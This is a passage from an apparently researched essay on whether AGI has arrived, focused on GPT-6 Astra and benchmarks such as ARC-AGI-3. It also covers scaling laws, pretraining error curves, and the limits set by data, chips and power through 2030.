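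The timing of the gains could help show whether institutions or AI systems are the main limit. If institutions are, output should rise steadily as people learn to use the tools, whichever model they have, but if AI systems are, output should jump when a better model comes out. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects they measured followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that AI systems are the main limit. Another study, by He and colleagues, could not separate the two explanations because the company's use of AI was rising steeply at each release. When they tested a fake release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

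New companies would be a cleaner test, because they have no old procedures to change. If they produce several times as much per employee as established rivals using the same models, institutions were the main obstacle. If they run into the same limits, the models probably lack something. He and colleagues found a hint of the first pattern within one company. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

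The gap between commits and releases is worth measuring again with each generation of models. If it narrows before companies have reorganised, the gradual view will have failed in the industry where it has the best evidence. If the gap stays wide even as METR's time horizons reach a month, the ability to do longer tasks will not be enough to bring about the economic change many people expect from AGI.

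## Whether AGI has already arrived, and how anyone could tell

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that an announcement of AGI would be unclear and would change little. OpenAI came close to making one on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to think that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He also said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but it "hasn't played out like that at all".

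Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more to come, so Huang had an obvious interest in the claim. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. But Altman, on a podcast at about the time of the launch, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

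AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Without any of these, it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI gave the term "AGI" legal force. Microsoft had invested heavily in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration.

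They later dropped the trigger. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the launch of Astra, Brockman said AGI no longer had a contractual meaning and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks OpenAI now uses the term just for marketing. Saying "AGI" now has far fewer consequences. Brockman's remark took no rights away from Microsoft, so Microsoft had no reason to challenge it, and no panel had to examine the evidence.

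### The scholarly case that AGI is here

Some researchers had placed the arrival of AGI well before Astra. Musser reports that in a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They judged the models by generality rather than skill, just as the first general-purpose computers counted as general despite being slow and unreliable. If generality is all that AGI requires, their conclusion follows, and GPT-4 qualified the day it came out. But most people who ask whether AGI is near want to know about something GPT-4 could not do.

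Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more demanding case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They propose judging machines as we judge people, by gathering evidence of increasing strength instead of looking for one decisive test. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California lists three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but AGI does not have to reach it because few people ever make such discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models had already reached the expert tier. They write that generally intelligent artificial systems exist "by reasonable standards", in a passage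 quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

They are right that the comparison should be with actual people, almost none of whom would win an olympiad medal. But Brooks's objection to GPT-4's exam results also applies here, since a model may win a medal without the other abilities that medallists usually have. Marcus similarly replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence.

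Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a set of 544 elementary questions in November 2026. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model has to answer each question, and slight variations of it, correctly every time. Google invited the public to submit more everyday questions that the latest models got wrong, though it also said that models had improved a good deal in six months.

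Chen and colleagues could answer that clever people make silly mistakes too. How many a system can make and still count as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition, which Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks is the main problem. She doubts that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but this is equally a reason to doubt claims that it isn't. Several groups have tried to address the problem by choosing a definition and attaching a scale or a test to it.

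### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. As AGI Society explains, the grid separates the breadth of a system's capabilities from its level of performance. A narrow system does one task or a few, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

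| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
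| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

The grid makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would accept level 1 as AGI, while people who expect AGI to transform the economy usually mean level 2 or 3. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tasks with the grid, so nobody can calculate Astra's level.

"Skilled adults" is also a less exact standard than it looks. By Martínez's estimates, GPT-4 scored higher on the bar exam than 62% of first-time candidates, which would make it Competent at that task. But it scored higher than just under half of those who passed, so it would not be Competent if only they counted as skilled.

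### Hendrycks's ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues did supply tasks. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points and is divided into narrower skills with their own tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
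| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled in two and a half years, but most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning, and the ability to handle sound and images.

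Because the scale adds up the scores for ten abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A model could score 90 and still remember nothing from one day to the next. If the researchers had used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have got zero. Adding the scores gives a reasonable measure of progress, but multiplying them is better for judging whether a model can do a job that needs all ten abilities, since the weakest one limits how well it can do that job.

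Brockman would probably dispute the score of zero for memory storage. He told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns from users and adapts to them. He added that scratchpads had worked far better than he thought reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they can make a system look more general than it is. Testing a model together with its notes, months after it was first given the material, could settle much of this disagreement.

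No one appears to have scored Astra on this scale. AGI Society found that Astra remains untested on several dimensions of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra also hasn't been tested against OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI has a test of tasks from paid occupations, called GDPval, but it published no result for Astra, EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

### Ten tasks and a bet

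At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems will be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If a panel judges that AI systems can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000).

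Two of the tasks are to follow the plot of a new film and of a new novel, well enough to answer questions about the characters' motives. The others are to:

- write biographies without making things up;
- write legal briefs without inventing cases;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description;
- turn any mathematical proof from the literature into a form that a computer can check;
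- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar;
- make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

A system can reach eight only by completing at least one of the three prize-worthy tasks, which hardly any human could do. The test is therefore harder than matching a well-educated adult, so a system could fail it and still meet the cognitive definition of AGI.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Some now look close to being achieved. OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise and check a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, although a more capable internal model had produced the proof. The task, however, covers any proof in the literature, and outsiders had not yet examined this one. Astra has also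 learned a large number of new video games, in the test that Brockman emphasised most at the launch.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

That test is the third version of ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet thinks that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Without its technical detail, his formula is roughly

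intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of D/(P + E)

D is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it needed to learn the task.

Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can calculate, so ARC-AGI is designed to control them instead. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, every puzzle is unique, which keeps D high. The puzzles require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as counting and the persistence of objects, which should make P matter less. A solver sees only a few examples, which keeps E low.

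In one of the public practice puzzles from the first version, a small grid turns into a larger one:

```
Input      Output
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. # .      . # . . . . . # .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # . # . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
```

The output has nine blocks. Wherever the input has a coloured cell (#), the matching block is a copy of the whole input, and the other blocks are empty. The solver must work out the rule from several such pairs and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right.

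| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | GPT-4o (2024): 5% | o3 (December 2024): 76–88%; GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026): above 90% |
| 2 | March 2025 | GPT-4o: 0% | Best contest entry (2025): 24%; GPT-5.6 Sol: above 90% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.37% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 62.7% or 99.9% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored 5%, which shows how little pretraining had helped with this kind of problem. The reasoning model o3 made the breakthrough on version 1, though its higher score took far more computing power than its lower one. Version 2 has more complex puzzles, and 1,455 teams entered its public contest in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's defining method as a "refinement loop", in which software improves a program for each puzzle step by step. The winner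 scored 24% but spent only about 20 cents a puzzle, so its score is weak evidence of what the most expensive models could do.

Version 3 replaces the grids with games. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal, and must learn by trial and error what the controls do and how to win, according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, all of which people can solve. The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as whether it finishes, so a system that wins only after many wasted actions gets little credit.

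The best models scored almost zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for Grok 4.20. The next generation did not do much better. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. He found Sol's 7.8% terribly low compared with people but remarkably high compared with other models. He guessed that by the end of the year, models would score so close to the maximum that the test could no longer be used to distinguish them.

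### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. It also controls what the model remembers, because each request otherwise starts afresh. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept OpenAI's hidden record of the model's earlier reasoning, and condensed it when it grew long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts.

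| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored almost perfectly with its memory intact, even at the lowest settings. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when its memory wasn't intact, but the score still fell more than a third short of perfect. Astra therefore seems to have lost most of its points on the Standard harness because it forgot things, not because it couldn't work out the games. The maximum setting was also cheaper with the adapter, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

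Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score relied on software unavailable to OpenAI's rivals and on heavy prompt tuning. The first complaint matters for ranking models, because only the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The rise on that harness from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is therefore the fairer measure of progress. The complaint matters less for judging what Astra can do, because people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next, and the software ARC Prize describes manages memory in a general way, with nothing written for particular games. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

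Astra was also efficient. Using the adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and says it was wrong. In Chollet's terms, E was lower for Astra than for people, but the same can't be said of P, because Astra had already read a large part of what people have written, and had perhaps trained on similar games. The test limits how useful specialist knowledge is, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should need less reading than a person, so a low action count would not satisfy him.

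As it played, Astra kept notes on each game in its own compact code, recording positions, rules and planned moves. Marcus welcomed this as a use of the explicit symbols he has long asked for. But he wrote that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that fails at a game ordinary people can learn does not meet this definition, but success shows only that it can learn games of this kind, which have fixed rules, definite goals and a small world. Before any model came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize had said that such a score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard afterwards. Mike Knoop, one of its founders,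 wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The same article gives a reason to prefer outside tests to a company's own. Archived copies of OpenAI's launch post show that five figures changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

### What it means when hard tests fall

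AI systems took about five years to beat version 1 of ARC-AGI, little more than one year for version 2, and just over five months for version 3, if one accepts the score with the adapter. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from early 2025, where it scored 57.2% even with tools, and on AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%.

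Chollet and his colleagues designed each version of ARC-AGI around something that models did badly at the time, and developers overcame each weakness faster than the last. This is strong evidence against treating a low score as a sign of a permanent limit. It also weakens the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen, because a model can't recall the rules of an unpublished game.

The record of beaten tests is much weaker evidence that the *remaining* weaknesses will disappear at the same speed. Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour answers that are easy to score. Once a test becomes famous, developers also have an incentive to train models for it. ARC Prize made 25 of its games public, according to The Decoder, and a company could write thousands more in the same style. Few benchmarks cover work that is hard to score, so slow progress there would hardly show up in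 the record. METR's recent judgment tasks, on which models did badly, are one of the few places where it does show up.

Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This seems the most useful criterion available, since it doesn't depend on any one test and anyone can refute a claim of AGI by producing such a task. By that standard AGI had not arrived in November 2026, when Google was still collecting everyday questions that the best models got wrong. The criterion should also cover tasks that take longer than a puzzle. Most people can start an unfamiliar job and be of some use after a month, and performance in a game with fixed rules is a poor guide to whether Astra could do the same.

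## Whether more computing power still buys more capability

AI systems beat each version of ARC-AGI faster than the one before, while developers kept adding computing power. Researchers have measured the effect of computing power most precisely for pretraining, where it predicts a model's average error well. Predicting what the model can do from that error is much harder.

### The Chinchilla law

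A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and its training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from limited model size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The second and third terms together are the reducible error,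 or reducible loss, which is the only part that more computing power can reduce.

The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

The reducible error is therefore about 0.25 and the total about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs a hundred times the computation. That increase halves the reducible error to 0.12 but lowers the total by only about 6%, to 1.81.

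The researchers built a model of this size, Chinchilla, as a test. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. Until then, developers had mostly spent extra computing power on larger models. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The capability developers get from a given amount of computing power therefore depends a good deal on how they use it.

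The coefficients are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They also found that the 2022 confidence intervals were so narrow that producing them would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed the cause, a setting that made the fitting program stop too early.

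| Training run | Computation | Reducible error, 2022 fit | Reducible error, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 100 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.030 |

In the re-fit, less error is left to remove, but it falls slightly faster as computation increases. A good reason to prefer the re-fit is that it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the 2022 coefficients imply about 70. But *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the standard fitting procedure starts from a grid of guesses whose range and spacing are entirely heuristic. In both fits, each hundredfold increase in computation cuts the reducible error by about half or slightly more. The fits differ on how close a model already is to the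 floor, E, which matters more for a forecast.

Ord, the Oxford philosopher who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, is much more pessimistic about the same kind of regularity. He says that companies have had to spend a million times as much to halve a model's errors. His figure fits an older law with no floor, in which the whole error is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is about a million. Chinchilla's formula does have a floor, so no amount of computation could halve a total error of 1.94. Ord is right that the returns in error diminish steeply, but whether the returns in usefulness also diminish is a separate question.

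### How a small fall in error can bring a new ability

The error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 200 is the result of a calculation, like the arrival time in the earlier train example. Raising the probability of the right result from 0.05 to 0.8 cuts the error on that token from 3.0 to 0.22. If nothing else changes, the average falls by 2.8/200, or 0.014. That is less than 1% of the total error, but the model has gone from nearly always getting the calculation wrong to usually getting it right.

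The effect is stronger in tasks with many steps, because errors compound. If mistakes are independent, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing 20 steps from 12% to 82%. A test that marks only the final answer would therefore show a jump from rarely completing the task to usually completing it.

The same fall of 0.014 could also come from slightly better guesses at punctuation throughout the text, which would bring no new ability. The law predicts the average error but not where the improvement will occur, so OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final error accurately from much smaller models without knowing everything GPT-4 would be able to do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction error to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

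### OpenAI's error curve

Until late 2026, outsiders had little information about whether the leading companies were still reducing pretraining error. That November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay presented the company's measurements from GPT-3.5 onward to support a proposal for common limits on development.

Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's average error. If the average error is L, perplexity is e^L, so L is the "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The last column below gives e^(−L), the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next.

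| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

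A gain of seven percentage points per token compounds over a passage. The model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does (e^(0.15 × 100)).

OpenAI associates GPT-3.5's error level with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with productive step-by-step reasoning, and levels below 0.8 with powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. It concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. The essay therefore shows that abilities appeared as the error fell, but not that anyone can predict the next ability from the curve. thezvi also doubts how far the lower error caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

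The shape of the curve matters most for the dispute over scaling. thezvi reads it as placing GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, even though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and he describes the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as huge, with an unreleased model lower still.

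His conclusion is reasonable because training a model to reason does not lower its perplexity, as OpenAI points out. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, but very little of that difference appears on the curve. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automating its research. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of research and computing, so the curve alone can't show how much of the improvement came from extra computing power.

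### Doubts about the curve

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures the error on a fixed snapshot of its own code. Private code is useful for this because it is unlikely to be in a model's training data. OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* called the internal codebase their best held-out test, meaning a test on text kept out of training. But one company's code is a narrow sample of what people write, and OpenAI admits that the amount of code is small, according to thezvi. Newer models' training data also covers newer programming tools, which could explain some of their advantage on recent code, although that would make the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 more surprising.

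The graph also may not correct for a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model with GPT-4's total error of 910 on the file would then go from 0.91 per token to 0.96 without being any worse. A later model that still scored 0.91 would have improved by about 0.045 on the old scale, more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So the flat stretch could hide some progress. Dividing the total error by the file's bytes instead of its tokens would avoid the problem.

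Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. A change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed it again. There is also a partial outside check from Microsoft, whose MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called that score roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies have therefore achieved errors well below GPT-4's, though both figures come from the same small dataset.

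The unknown floor is harder to deal with, because the same curve can represent ordinary progress or a very large leap depending on its value. If E for this code is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 cut the reducible error by 37%, from 0.41 to 0.26. If E is 0.7, it cut the reducible error by 71%, from 0.21 to 0.06. If the reducible error on code also halves with every hundredfold increase in computation, the first cut would take about 20 times GPT-4's computation and the second about 4,000 times, or better methods with the same effect.

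A low perplexity score also does not prove that a model's answers are accurate, as Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The curve also does not show how companies rank. Willison (2026) noted when GPT-6.2 Astra came out that the model scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Anthropic has not published a comparable curve.

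### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

A developer can also use computing power after pretraining, in two ways. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model better at working through steps. The model can then write out more steps before it answers, which uses more computing power for each question. Pretraining is a large one-time cost that the developer can spread over all users, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

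Ord has tried to estimate from OpenAI's published graphs how much extra reinforcement learning it takes to match the gain from letting a model write more tokens. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two well-known tests, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. At this rate, a developer needs a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model write ten times as many tokens.

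Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first. Suppose it makes up 1% of a model's training cost. Multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total, but multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger for the same gain. Developers have already made the cheap increase. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His estimate rests on a few models from one company because other developers keep this information confidential. However, the similar performance of their models suggests that none had found a much better rate.

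Epoch AI agreed with part of this in 2025. It expected developers to expand reasoning training about tenfold every few months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $100 to compute today would cost $2.50 in a year. This is compatible with Ord's pessimism because his costs are for reaching a new level of ability, while Epoch AI's are for a level that some model has already reached. Ord's costs matter more for when the first AGI could exist, and Epoch AI's for how soon ordinary companies could afford to use it.

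Frontier models can need far more computing power at answer time to improve their scores. On the first version of ARC-AGI, o3 used 172 times as much to raise its score from 76% to 88%. Better software around the model sometimes makes the extra reasoning unnecessary, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 by preserving the model's memory.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

In November 2024, press reports claimed that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Altman denied that progress had hit a wall.

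OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, presented it as demonstrating both the power and the limits of pretraining. Karpathy wrote at the time that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers stood for about ten times the pretraining computation. Under the scaling law's 2022 coefficients, a tenfold increase split equally between model size and data reduces the reducible error by about 29%. The modest improvement was therefore consistent with the scaling law, although people who had expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had reason to be disappointed.

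GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's and withdrew it from developers within months. This helps explain why pretraining error hardly fell in the models that OpenAI sold to most customers. Chinchilla's ratio is optimal only for the computation used in training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also counts the computation used to answer users and finds that a developer with many users should train a smaller model on more data. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users can use 17% less computation in total by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. Meta similarly trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far beyond Chinchilla's ratio.

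Hardware pushed in the same direction. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts, Nesov points to the memory available to chips connected closely enough to work as one. Nvidia's older eight-chip systems have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while its newer 72-chip systems have 14 to 20. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits only in the newer systems. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of them, in mid to late 2026. OpenAI's error curve turned down sharply in 2026, which fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it.

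When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. A company's promises are weak evidence, but GPT-6 Astra and the mathematics results followed within the year.

The people who said AI had hit a wall were largely right about OpenAI's main products, which gained little from better pretraining over the next year. They were wrong to infer that AI progress would stop, because reasoning models were already replacing pretraining as the source of gains. If the 2026 part of OpenAI's curve is sound, they were also wrong that pretraining itself had stopped producing gains.

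### Data, chips, power and money to 2030

Future growth in pretraining depends on four things that developers must buy or build. Much of the hardware for the next few years is already on order, so the outlook is clearer up to 2030 than after it.

| Pretraining computation | Growth per year from GPT-4's training in 2022 | Reducible error compared with GPT-4's, by the 2022 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times GPT-4's, around 2029 | about 2.6-fold | 36% |
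| 10,000 times GPT-4's, in 2030 | about 3.2-fold | 25% |

The first row assumes a site with about 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which the richest companies could be using for training between 2028 and 2030. The second comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of how large a training run would be feasible by the end of the decade, which found that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits. Neither row accounts for better training methods, which would lower the error further.

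Data could become scarce within the same period. Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations would be best used to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion tokens. That is close to 900 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training computation and about 20 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, so this run would need almost all of it. Developers can repeat good text a few times with little loss, add images and video, or have models write new material. Reinforcement learning needs far less text but depends on a supply of problems with checkable answers. The shortage is therefore more likely to reduce the return on computing power than to stop training.

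If each Nvidia processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the first 100,000 behind GPT-6 Astra use 0.2 gigawatts, and the 400,000 still to come would bring the total to 1 gigawatt. A 2-gigawatt site would need the output of about two large nuclear reactors. Companies must also divide these chips between training and serving customers. Nesov thinks a company needs many hundreds of megawatts of the newer systems just to offer a large model to all its users.

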